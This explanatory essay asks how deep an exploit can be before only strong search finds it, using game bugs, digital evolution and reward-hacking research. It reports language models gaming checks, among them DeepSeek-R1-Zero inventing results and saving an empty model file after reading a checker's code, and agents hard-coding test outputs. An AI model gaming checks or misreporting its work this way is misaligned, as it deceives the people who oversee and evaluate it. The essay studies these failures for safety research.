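# Shallow and deep exploits, and which of them need strong search

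## What makes an exploit shallow or deep

An exploit is an unintended way to get a high score or a forbidden effect out of a game, simulator, test or program, one the designer would have blocked. People look for exploits on purpose, but automatic methods that search for high scores find them too, often to the surprise of whoever set up the search. Exploits differ in how much has to go right before they produce any result. One view in AI safety is that optimizers that improve by small steps will find only the exploits that need little to go right, while long ones take planning or insight. If so, the more elaborate failures should appear only with AI systems that search well.

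A standard example of a shallow exploit comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earned more. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

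*Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) describes a run of Super Mario World, a Nintendo platform game, composed in an emulator. For about the first 100 seconds, the run moves the level's objects to chosen positions. A glitch then sends the console's processor to the memory that holds those positions. The processor treats them as instructions, which direct it to the incoming controller data, so the player's button presses then become the program. This is called arbitrary code execution, which means making a program run instructions of the user's choice through ordinary inputs. An earlier run on the speedrunning site TASVideos (2013) used the same glitch to jump from one of the opening levels straight to the credits.

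The boat earns points for every target it hits, so a lap that catches two targets scores higher than a lap that catches one, and an agent can improve its circle bit by bit. If Masterjun had done only half of his preparations, the result would have looked like an ordinary, clumsy game of Mario, with no sign that the objects were nearing the right arrangement.

### Who is searching, and how

Researchers call an exploit reward hacking when a trained system finds it and gains reward from it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes, separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. The boat gamed its training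 signal, and the Mario run broke an intended constraint, although a human made that run.

A local optimizer makes small changes to its current solution and keeps those that improve the score. Gradient descent works this way, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network in whichever direction improves the score. A simple evolutionary algorithm does too, making random changes to a set of candidate solutions and continuing from the best of them. Planning, by contrast, means working out a sequence of steps in a model of the system before taking any of them, as a chess player does.

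Strong search is any search that can find a sequence whose early steps bring no gain, whether by planning, systematic exploration or a very large number of trials. Its strength depends on both the method and the budget. A crude evolutionary algorithm is weak search with a few hundred attempts but may be strong search with enough billions of them. Saying that a local optimizer "cannot" find some exploit is therefore incomplete without saying how long it may run.

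### Depth, length and knowledge

The depth of an exploit is the number of steps the finder must complete before gaining anything. Its length is the total number of actions in it. The CoastRunners loop is long, because the boat keeps circling and each lap takes many steering movements, but it is shallow, because hitting the first target earns points even if the boat never hits the second.

An exploit's depth depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account. In a video game that might mean every frame, which would make even the boat's path to its first target dozens of steps deep. But the loop is easy to find, presumably because a boat steering at random in a small lagoon will sometimes hit a target. A useful measure of depth therefore has to account for how far random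 play gets.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, supply one. Their effective horizon is, roughly, the number of moves that a searcher must look ahead exhaustively before random play from there on is enough to tell good moves from bad. To make this exact they take a simple algorithm that, at each turn, tries every sequence of *k* actions and follows each with *m* random playouts. With *A* actions available at every turn, the effective horizon is

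*H* = min over *k* of (*k* + log<sub>*A*</sub> *m<sub>k</sub>*),

where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the smallest number of playouts that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of ending with the best possible policy. For episodes of *T* moves the whole search costs *T*²*A<sup>H</sup>* moves, so each extra unit of *H* multiplies the cost by the number of available actions.

Three toy games from the same paper show what *H* measures. In the first, only one sequence of *T* moves earns a reward. *H* is about as large as *T*, and a searcher may have to try a large share of the *A<sup>T</sup>* possible sequences. In the second, every correct move earns a point, and *H* barely depends on *T*. The third is the same as the second except that the player receives all the points together at the end, and *H* stays just as low. Delaying the reward therefore doesn't make a game deep. A player who gets one more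 move right still ends with a higher total, and random playouts reveal that difference. To "bring a gain", an early step has to raise the eventual total, no matter when that total arrives.

Real games can require far less experience to learn than the worst case. Under the worst-case formula, learning the first 50 moves of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions to choose from, would take more than 10<sup>25</sup> moves of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues put the effective horizon at no more than 10.2, and two standard learning algorithms solved the task in under 1.5 million moves.

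Farquhar and colleagues make a related distinction between single-step and multi-step reward hacking. A hack is multi-step if at least two of its steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient for the overall return". A coding agent that hard-codes the expected outputs of a test hacks in a single step, while one that first writes overly easy tests and then writes poor code to pass them needs two. Every reward hack with a depth of two or more is multi-step in this sense, but many multi-step hacks earn reward from the start. Read literally, the definition would include the boat's loop, because no single target yields the whole score. The coding agent's easy tests also earned a separate reward for being valid.

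The knowledge an exploit requires is separate from its depth. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained language models on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could beat with one command that ends the program before any test runs. This exploit has a depth of one, but a model that does not know that a clean exit can pass for success will not try it, and the researchers put hints about the hacks in the prompt.

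An exploit that takes more than one step can also be easy to find. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model on it and report how well that model did. The automatic checker required a report containing three numbers and a model file, but it never opened the model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers for the report and saved an empty file under the model file's name. The exploit had a depth of at least two because the checker required both files. Reading the code removed the need to guess blindly at file names and formats, which might have taken a very long time.

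A system's prior is what it already tends to do before it searches, because of its design or earlier training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a language model's starting behaviour limits what reinforcement learning will explore, and that the results depend on whether the base model already covers the high-reward behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues can include the prior in their measure by replacing the random playouts with playouts by a pre-trained policy, and they report that the revised measure predicts how much the pre-training helps. One learner can therefore easily find an exploit that another learner cannot find in the same game.

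### The claim in two strengths

An essay on turntrout.pages.dev argues that an agent that picks whichever possible plan an evaluator grades highest has an incentive to find plans that fool the evaluator. A local optimizer never surveys all possible plans, so training by small steps might be safe from the cleverer kinds of cheating, but this is disputed.

The strong form of the claim is that local optimizers find only one-step exploits. A single clear case of a local optimizer reaching an exploit of depth two or more, with no reward for the early steps, would refute it. Farquhar and colleagues come close to providing one. In one of their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning first settled on a hack that needed little coordination between two steps, and later found a better one that did need coordination. This counts against the strong form, but only modestly, because the episodes were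 only two steps long and the easier hack may have served as a stepping stone. A stepping stone is an intermediate result that brings a deeper one within reach, and that either earns reward or is kept by the search for its own sake.

A local method can get far from where it started through a series of small improvements. According to Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, attributes its originality to millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another, each of which improved its play at the time. AlphaGo was playing Go legitimately, but a learner that accumulates small gains does so in the same way whether or not they are legitimate.

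The weak form is the claim that the chance of finding an exploit falls steeply with depth unless something supplies the missing signal. One surprising discovery cannot refute this, so evidence against it would have to come from comparisons. It would count against the claim if the same optimizer, with the same prior and number of trials, found deep exploits about as often as shallow ones when nothing rewarded the early steps, or if adding a reward for those steps made no difference.

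Laidlaw and colleagues offer some indirect support from ordinary tasks. In 155 small game environments, they checked whether the move that looks best under random play is always the best move. Where it was, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million moves in 80 of 104 environments (about 77 percent). Where it was not, PPO succeeded in 15 of 51 (about 29 percent). The drop is what we would expect under the weak form, and the 15 successes are hard to reconcile with an absolute barrier. The 24 failures in the first group also fit the weak form, at least loosely, because the best move's advantage under random play can be tiny. In the toy game where only one sequence is rewarded, the right first move does look best, but by so little that a learner would need an enormous number of playouts to notice.

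Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for language models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They had models play the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a file system in which the researchers had planted the answer, at six levels of concealment. At the lowest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the model had to list the directory to find it. At higher levels, the file was one or two folders down among decoys, and at the highest it was encrypted, with the key in another folder. Over 30 runs per model at each level, models read the file steadily less often as the answer became better hidden. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read it in every run at the lowest level and never at any other.

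This agrees with the weak form but does not isolate the effect of depth. The figures for those two models fell sharply when the prompt stopped telling them where to look, which took away knowledge more than it added a step. The figures also don't distinguish a model that failed to find the file from one that was unwilling to search for it. In another Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a bug that would have revealed letters and declined to use it on the grounds that doing so would break the rules.

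The weak form's clause "unless something supplies the missing signal" could also be used to explain away every counterexample, since in hindsight one can nearly always name something that helped. The clause is only legitimate if there is evidence of the help apart from the success itself, such as points the game awarded, an intermediate result the method stored, or a hint in the prompt.

### Four questions for any case

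The same four questions apply to a boat, a speedrunner and a language model:

1. How deep was the exploit? How many steps had to be right before any of them brought a gain?
2. What was there to reward the finder on the way, by design or by accident?
3. What did the finder know beforehand, from instruction, earlier training or access to the code?
4. How many trials did it take, counting the failures?

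In CoastRunners, the depth is about one and every target gave reward, which answers the first two questions. On the third, OpenAI lists human demonstrations among the possible remedies, which suggests that the agent had none to learn from. On the fourth, OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of training games, but this matters little because, under both forms of the claim, a local optimizer should find a shallow exploit with constant reward.

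The number of trials matters far more when the depth is large. If an exploit takes ten unrewarded steps, finding it after a trillion random attempts would contradict the strong form but not the weak form. If a learner with no relevant training and no hints found it within a hundred attempts, that would be evidence against the weak form too.

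## Why steps that earn nothing defeat trial and error

Suppose a game has ten steps and offers 18 actions at each, the number in the full set of Atari controls. Only one action is right at each step. A wrong one leads to a dead end, but the attempt continues, and the player scores only after ten right choices in a row. Researchers call this kind of game a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In the previous section's terms, this game has a depth of ten.

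There are 18<sup>10</sup> possible sequences, or about 3.6 trillion, and a player who chooses at random needs that many attempts on average to succeed. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take about 113 years. Never repeating a sequence would halve the average time, while adding an eleventh step would multiply it by 18.

If the game instead awards a point after each right step, the player can try actions for the first step until one scores, keep it, and move on to the next step. That takes at most 18 trials per step, or 180 in all, about 20 billion times fewer than before. The only change is that the player learns of each success as it happens.

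A prior can have much of the same effect without any extra points. If a player has seen similar locks and picks the right action half the time at every step, the chance of opening this one is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, and success takes about 1,024 attempts on average. But the prior has to give the right action a reasonable chance at every step. If the player picks the right action at one of the ten steps only one time in a million, the average rises to 512 million attempts. If the player never picks it, the lock will never open.

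A model lets the player search without touching the real lock. If the model shows which moves lead to dead ends, 180 checks are again enough. The search is harder when every sequence leads to a different state and no state looks wrong, as may happen in a computer's memory. The player can then work from both ends, listing every state that five actions can reach from the start and every state from which five actions can reach the goal. Each list covers 18<sup>5</sup> (about 1.9 million) sequences, and any state on both lists gives a complete solution. This method requires an exact description of the goal and a way to run the actions backwards, but the player then needs only one attempt on the real lock.

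The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates the general point with a lock that has two actions per step. With *H* steps, simple random exploration needs on the order of 2<sup>*H*</sup> attempts, whereas someone who already knows how the system works can plan fairly easily, ignoring the computation required.

### No direction before the first success

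Much of reinforcement learning relies on policy gradients. A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses actions, usually a set of probabilities that a neural network computes. A policy-gradient method makes a batch of attempts, then raises the probability of the actions in the better ones and lowers it in the worse ones. In a simple form, the update from *N* attempts is

*g* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *b*) ∇ log π(*τ<sub>i</sub>*),

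where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, *b* is the average reward in the batch, and the last term is the change to the network that would make the actions of attempt *i* more probable. If every attempt at the lock scores zero, every *R<sub>i</sub>* − *b* is zero, and the update is zero too. An attempt with nine right steps counts for exactly as much as an attempt with none.

The landscape does have a slight slope. For a player who starts by choosing at random, making the right first action slightly more likely raises the chance of success only by that small increase times the one-in-198-billion chance of getting the other nine steps right. An optimizer could follow this slope if it could calculate it exactly, but a learner that estimates it from attempts will almost always get zero. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes the same problem on a chain where one of four actions leads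 a step forward and the other three lead a step back. In its experiments, it treats a chain of depth 5 as very easy and one of depth 20 as hard.

Q-learning and similar methods, which keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring, have the same difficulty. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* shows that on a lock, estimates that start at zero all stay at zero until the learner first completes the required sequence.

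Language models can get stuck this way too. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a problem that a model never solves in any of its sampled attempts contributes no gradient under four training methods, including the widely used GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which rare success contributed to a 14-billion-parameter model's failure to learn to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repositories. Only about 5 percent of the model's attempts passed any test. The engineers had stabilized training, but the average reward was about 0.18 at step 146, no better than the 0.20 at step 16, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. The run also used only about 280 problems, and a single reward at the end of an attempt couldn't show which of about ten commands had made the difference.

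### How far ahead a learner must look

Most games lie somewhere between the lock with one prize at the end and the lock with a point at every step. The effective horizon from the previous section, which measures how far ahead a searcher must look if later moves are random, places them on that scale. Laidlaw and colleagues derive an upper bound for it. For a searcher who looks one move ahead, and leaving out smaller logarithmic terms, the bound is

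*H* ≲ 1 + log<sub>*A*</sub>(*Q* · *V* / Δ²).

Here *A* is the number of actions, *Q* is the average score when random play follows a given move, *V* is the best possible score, and Δ is the gap in average score between the best move and the next best. The bound uses the largest value of the expression along the best path.

In the lock with a single prize, the right first move followed by random play succeeds once in 18<sup>9</sup> attempts, and a wrong first move never succeeds. *Q* and Δ are therefore both 18<sup>−9</sup>, and *V* is 1. The bound is 1 + 9 = 10, so looking ahead gives no advantage over trying everything. If each right step earns a point, Δ is at least 1, *Q* is at most 2 and *V* is 10, so the bound is about 2.

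To test the measure on their 155 game environments, Laidlaw and colleagues needed to know every state a player could reach, so they wrote a program to list them all. Of the environments, 67 were based on Atari games, 55 were computer-generated video-game levels from Procgen, and 33 were grid puzzles from MiniGrid. Each environment had 3 to 18 actions and lasted 10 to 200 moves. PPO, a policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy in 95 of them, and DQN, a form of Q-learning, did so in 117 given the same number of moves.

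The table compares three ways to predict how much experience PPO would need. The error is the median factor by which predictions missed the actual amount. The last column shows how often each method, using the best possible cut-off, correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with PPO's real cost | Median error | Success or failure predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
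| Worst-case formula | 0.24 | 72 billion-fold | 63% |
| States × actions × moves | 0.26 | 20-fold | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31-fold | 86% |

The worst-case formula barely improves on always guessing that PPO will succeed, which would have been right 61 percent of the time. The formula based on the number of states comes closest in size but is a poor guide to which games are harder. The effective horizon ranks the games well, including for DQN, where the correlation is 0.74.

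The measure was worse at predicting the effect of extra rewards, and that effect matters more for exploits. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with added intermediate rewards. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A rival measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed window, reached 0.70 for DQN but 0.20 for PPO.

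The original test used games in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance to the same 155 environments by making the game repeat the player's previous action a quarter of the time. They also built an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores purely at random and then looks no more than five moves ahead. It solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

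Random exploration and a short look ahead therefore account for much of what standard algorithms achieve in these games, as we would expect if the algorithms mostly solve shallow problems. The comparison is somewhat biased in SQIRL's favor because the researchers tuned it separately for each environment. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalization, which is applying what was learned in one state to similar states, so a learner that generalizes well could solve games that seem too deep for it.

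### Evolving a logic function

If the weak form of the claim is true, removing rewards for the early steps should make a deep result much rarer, even if nothing else changes. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested almost exactly that in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They studied populations of small computer programs that copied themselves in Avida, a software platform for experiments on artificial evolution. Each program was a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and copying introduced random errors. Programs that ran faster left more offspring.

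A program could run faster by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. Harder functions multiplied its speed by more, from 2 for the simplest to 32 for EQU. To perform EQU, a program had to read two strings and output a 1 wherever they matched and a 0 wherever they differed, with every bit correct. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but couldn't perform any of the functions, and no single mutation of that ancestor could produce even the simplest one.

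When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, but none of 50 did when they rewarded only EQU. Populations in the second group tried more different programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million) because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. The gap between 23 and zero is far too large to be chance. Zero in 50 doesn't show that EQU was impossible without the other rewards, though, since even a true success rate of 6 percent would produce that result about one time in 20.

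The populations needed rewards for some simpler functions, but no single function or pair of functions was essential. Lenski and colleagues also tried 36 sets of rules in which one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing, with ten populations under each. EQU evolved at least once under every set of rules, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34 percent).

The researchers could trace every ancestor of a successful program and see how simpler functions led to EQU. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th change along the line of descent. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so most of EQU had evolved for other uses before one last mutation completed it.

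Of the 111 changes along the path, 45 helped the program, 48 made no difference and 18 did harm. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these two came immediately before EQU and destroyed a simpler function. When the researchers reversed it in the program that first performed EQU, that program could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful change one step earlier.

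Those three cases bear on the strong claim that local optimizers find only one-step exploits. EQU was an intended goal rather than an exploit, but mutation and selection work the same way for both. In each case, the last two mutations worked only in combination, and the first was harmful on its own. A search that rejected every harmful change would have missed that route. Avida keeps a whole population, so a weakened program can survive long enough to mutate again. In the closely studied population, only two individuals ever carried the damaged version.

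Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this question "reachability" in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an essay on how training might produce AI systems that do their own searching. A local search can reach a solution only if a path of roughly increasing scores leads there, and much depends on how far the path can depart from a steady increase. In Avida, the path could include a loss of more than half a program's fitness, provided that the reward was one mutation away. But no population crossed the much wider gap between the ancestor and EQU when the simpler functions earned no reward.

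### When the score points the wrong way

Unrewarded steps leave a learner without guidance, but in some games the rewards favor the wrong direction. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a lock in which each right step loses the player a fraction of a point and a dead end carries no penalty. In a ten-step lock, the player loses a total of one point before reaching a prize of up to five. A learner that follows the score will soon learn to take the dead end, and the more closely it follows the score, the less likely it is to find the prize.

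Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive. They compare them to a woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers pull outward and loosens only when they push further in. A score that measures how close the fingers are to escaping would penalize the inward push, even though escape requires it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious a goal is, the less informative its score tends to be along the way.

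Their alternative is to ignore the goal and reward whatever is new. In novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate a score for how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already seen:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> dist(*x*, *μ<sub>i</sub>*),

which is the average distance between behaviour *x* and its *k* nearest neighbours *μ<sub>i</sub>*. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. Candidates with high scores become the parents of the next ones. The algorithm checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

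Lehman and Stanley tested this by evolving small neural networks to steer simulated robots through two mazes. One version of the experiment scored robots higher the closer they finished to the exit. The other, novelty search, scored them higher the further they finished from where earlier robots had ended up. The harder maze had dead ends near the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Rewarding closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. Choosing parents at random solved it in 4, so rewarding closeness did no better than random selection. In the easier maze, rewarding closeness and novelty search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

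Novelty search treats any new behaviour as a possible stepping stone, whether or not the score rewards it. Its success depends on what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final position, so a vast number of different networks mapped to a limited set of places, and the maze's outer walls kept that set small. They worried that without those walls, robots could keep finding new places outside the maze without learning anything about getting through it.

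The combination lock shows the same dependence. If the search records how many right steps each attempt made before a dead end, the first attempt to reach a third right step counts as new, and the search will keep it and build on it. This works almost as well as giving a point for each step. But if every wrong sequence leads to a different meaningless state, nearly all 3.6 trillion results count as new, and keeping them doesn't help the search. Someone who chooses a useful description of behaviour has therefore already supplied some knowledge of the problem. Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it reaches and starts again from them, requires a similar choice about which situations to treat as different.

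### Getting past the unrewarded steps

A searcher can overcome depth with intermediate reward, a prior, a model or enough trials, and a little of one can replace a lot of another. A single reward after the fifth step of the lock splits it into two locks of five steps, which cuts the average from 3.6 trillion attempts to about 3.8 million. Adding a prior that is right half the time at each step cuts the average to 64. A deep exploit in a real system may therefore need much less search than its number of steps suggests, if the designer happens to reward something halfway.

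Intermediate reward can also come from easier versions of the same problem. *TorsionNet* (2020) analyses a series of two-action locks, each one step longer than the last, with the same right actions at the steps they have in common. A learner that works through the series at random needs on the order of *A* · *T*³ samples to open a lock of length *T*, where *A* is the number of actions. Without the series, it needs on the order of 2<sup>*T*</sup>. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, a 30-step lock takes 54,000 samples with the series and about a billion without it. The series has no advantage for a ten-step lock, which takes 2,000 samples with it and 1,024 without.

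Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found something similar with a language model on a graph-search problem that it initially never solved. They tried methods that used denser rewards, encouraged more varied answers or assigned credit more precisely to individual steps, but the model didn't improve with any of them. It began to improve when they added easier examples, without changing the learning algorithm. They had to write their own versions of several of the failed methods, and they tested only one kind of problem. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every denser reward will act like the points in the lock, which go to every right step and no wrong one.

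Whether a prior can replace a model depends on how regular the system is. In a comment under the essay by Hubinger and colleagues, a reader proposed a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After each turn, the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a function that gives unrelated results for similar inputs. After ten turns, the first bit decides who wins. Experience from earlier games is almost no use, because knowing a good move in one position doesn't help a player find one in the next. But a player who can compute the hashes can check all 1,024 possible games before making a move.

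Enough trials will open the lock without any reward, prior or model, but whether that many are practical depends on the speed and cost of each attempt. At a million attempts per second, the average wait for the ten-step lock falls from 113 years to 41 days. At one attempt per minute, it would be almost seven million years.

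## An Atari bug found by a simple evolutionary algorithm

A very basic local optimizer found a bug worth almost a million points in the Atari game Q\*bert. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether an evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with newer ones on eight Atari games. Their algorithm has no model of the game and does not plan, so the bug is a useful test of the claim that local optimizers find only shallow exploits.

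In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour and earns points, and changing every cube completes the level. Enemies get in the way, including Coily, a purple spring that chases the player.

### How the algorithm works

A neural network with about 1.7 million weights plays the game. It receives the last four screen images, shrunk and in shades of grey, and chooses a joystick action. The weights start out random, so the network knows nothing about Q\*bert or any other game. Training then repeats four steps:

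1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add a little random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Have each copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Average the noise in those 50, counting higher ranks more heavily, and add the result to the current network.

If *θ* is the current set of weights, *ε<sub>i</sub>* the noise in the copy ranked *i*, and *σ* the size of the noise, the new weights are

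*θ* + *σ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* *ε<sub>i</sub>*, with *w<sub>i</sub>* proportional to log(50.5) − log(*i*).

The best copy contributes about 8 percent of the average and the fiftieth about 0.02 percent. Because only rank matters, the best copy has the same influence whether it scores a million points or wins by ten. A single lucky game therefore changes the network only a little, and the network will probably learn a trick only if later copies repeat it.

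Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues count as five hours on 800. That allowed at most a few thousand updates, each of which takes about 800 games. Even 5,000 updates would take about four million games, which is about a millionth of the attempts that the ten-step combination lock requires on average.

### A loop that pays on every lap

In one of the two odd solutions, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until Coily is next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the agent earns points for the kill, and the cycle starts again.

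Chrabaszcz and colleagues first thought that each jump cost the agent a life but earned enough points to win it back. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead report that a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life, so the agent can continue until time runs out. Players had also found a version of this. One player, in an AtariAge forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), describes luring Coily to the top cube and jumping off just as it arrives, and says that this works every time.

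This exploit is shallow because a copy that jumps off the edge while Coily is nearby gets points immediately, and careless play will sometimes produce that jump by accident. Other learning methods have found similar tricks. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents in the game Road Runner that learn to die at a precise moment on the first level, which lets them repeat part of it and earn more than they could on the harder second level. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards in Montezuma's Revenge.

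### The bug after level one

In the other solution, the agent completes the first level and then hops from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes start to blink, the game doesn't advance to the second level, and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best result at around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

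The table gives the average score and spread over 30 test games for each of three training runs. It also includes results for a more elaborate evolutionary algorithm from OpenAI, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues rebuilt for comparison. Each column ranks the runs separately, so a row doesn't necessarily show the same run at different times.

| Run | Simple algorithm, 1 hour | Simple algorithm, 5 hours | OpenAI's algorithm, 5 hours |
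|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The spread in the best run is larger than the average because the agent usually failed to trigger the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that 22 of 30 test games ended with a low score, but they don't say which run those games came from. The figures fit the best run, since eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 6,000 would produce almost exactly its average and spread.

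All 30 games used the same network and differed only in how long the agent stood idle at the start, up to 30 actions. That difference made the trick fail most of the time. The network had probably learned a sequence of moves that often leads to the bug, without learning to recognize the situation that triggers it. A player who understood the cause could have adjusted to the delay.

None of the three runs was using the bug after the first hour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried averaging 10, 20, 100, 200 and 400 copies instead of 50, with three runs for each number, so they trained the simple algorithm on Q\*bert 18 times. The bug appeared in one of the simple algorithm's three runs in the table and in none of the three with OpenAI's algorithm. These are too few runs to show which algorithm is better at finding bugs.

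### How deep was the bug?

Completing the level takes many hops, but they add almost nothing to the exploit's depth, because the agent benefits from doing so even if it never triggers the bug. It gets points for each newly coloured cube and a bonus at the end of the level. The depth therefore depends on what else has to happen before the extra points begin.

Players have partly worked out how to trigger the bug. In mckafka99's thread, one player reproduced it on a real console, which rules out a fault in the researchers' emulator. The player copied the agent's route through the first level, waited for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. The Atari Compendium, a reference site, also describes a slight pause before the first jump as the difference between the glitch and a normal next round.

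The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found these tricks. But another player in mckafka99's thread remembered setting off the same bug years earlier, without analyzing the game, by impatiently tugging at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus. Coily was always on the board when it happened. The player could never trigger the bug reliably and tended to die before noticing any extra points.

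In 2020, a player called ChildOfCv suggested a possible cause in a thread that LS650 (2018) had opened on the same forum. ChildOfCv had noticed that the timer for the end-of-level bonus sits in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions for objects on the pyramid. In the agent's game, the agent finished the level with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. ChildOfCv suggested that another known bug then moved Coily two rows instead of one, to a row that doesn't exist. The game would keep writing Coily's position over the timer, so the timer would never reach zero and the level would never end. ChildOfCv had not reproduced this and called it just a theory.

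Both accounts suggest that the unrewarded part is short, perhaps a particular arrangement of the two characters, a pause and a hop. Neither establishes how many of these are necessary. The agent may also lose no points by doing some of them, since it has to finish the level somewhere and finishing near Coily may score as much as finishing elsewhere. If one completed level in a thousand happens to end in the right way, then once most copies can complete the level, more than half of all updates will include at least one game that triggers the bug.

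The published evidence doesn't settle whether the bug is deep enough to refute the strong form of the claim. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing algorithms, and they don't report when a copy first triggered the bug or what the network was doing just before. They released their code, so someone could test this directly by training the same algorithm on a version of the game that gives no points before the end of level one.

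The result does show that an exploit can be long, obscure and high-scoring without needing strong search. It also fits the weak form, as does a failure in the submarine game Seaquest. The same simple algorithm that found the million-point bug usually failed to learn that the submarine must surface for air. Most runs of the evolutionary algorithms settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Surfacing would have let the agent keep playing, but it meant leaving the targets for a while, and the agent had not learned to notice that its oxygen was low.

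### Older exploits from digital evolution

The Q\*bert bug belongs to a long history of surprises in digital evolution, the use of mutation and selection inside computers. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 of them from 90 submissions. They chose the stories for being surprising and didn't count experiments in which nothing odd happened, so the collection can show what evolution has found but not how often such surprises occur. The 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues documents similar behaviour in reinforcement learning and language models.

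In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that slow an aircraft to a stop as it lands on a carrier. A good controller had to stop the plane without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the landing was recorded as perfectly gentle.

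A slightly stronger force would normally have made the score worse, so a search that increased the force gradually would have returned to weaker forces. But a single jump to an enormous force was enough to reach the exploit. The speed of the discovery suggests that some of the earliest random controllers were already producing such forces. An exploit can therefore be very far from any sensible solution and still have a depth of one.

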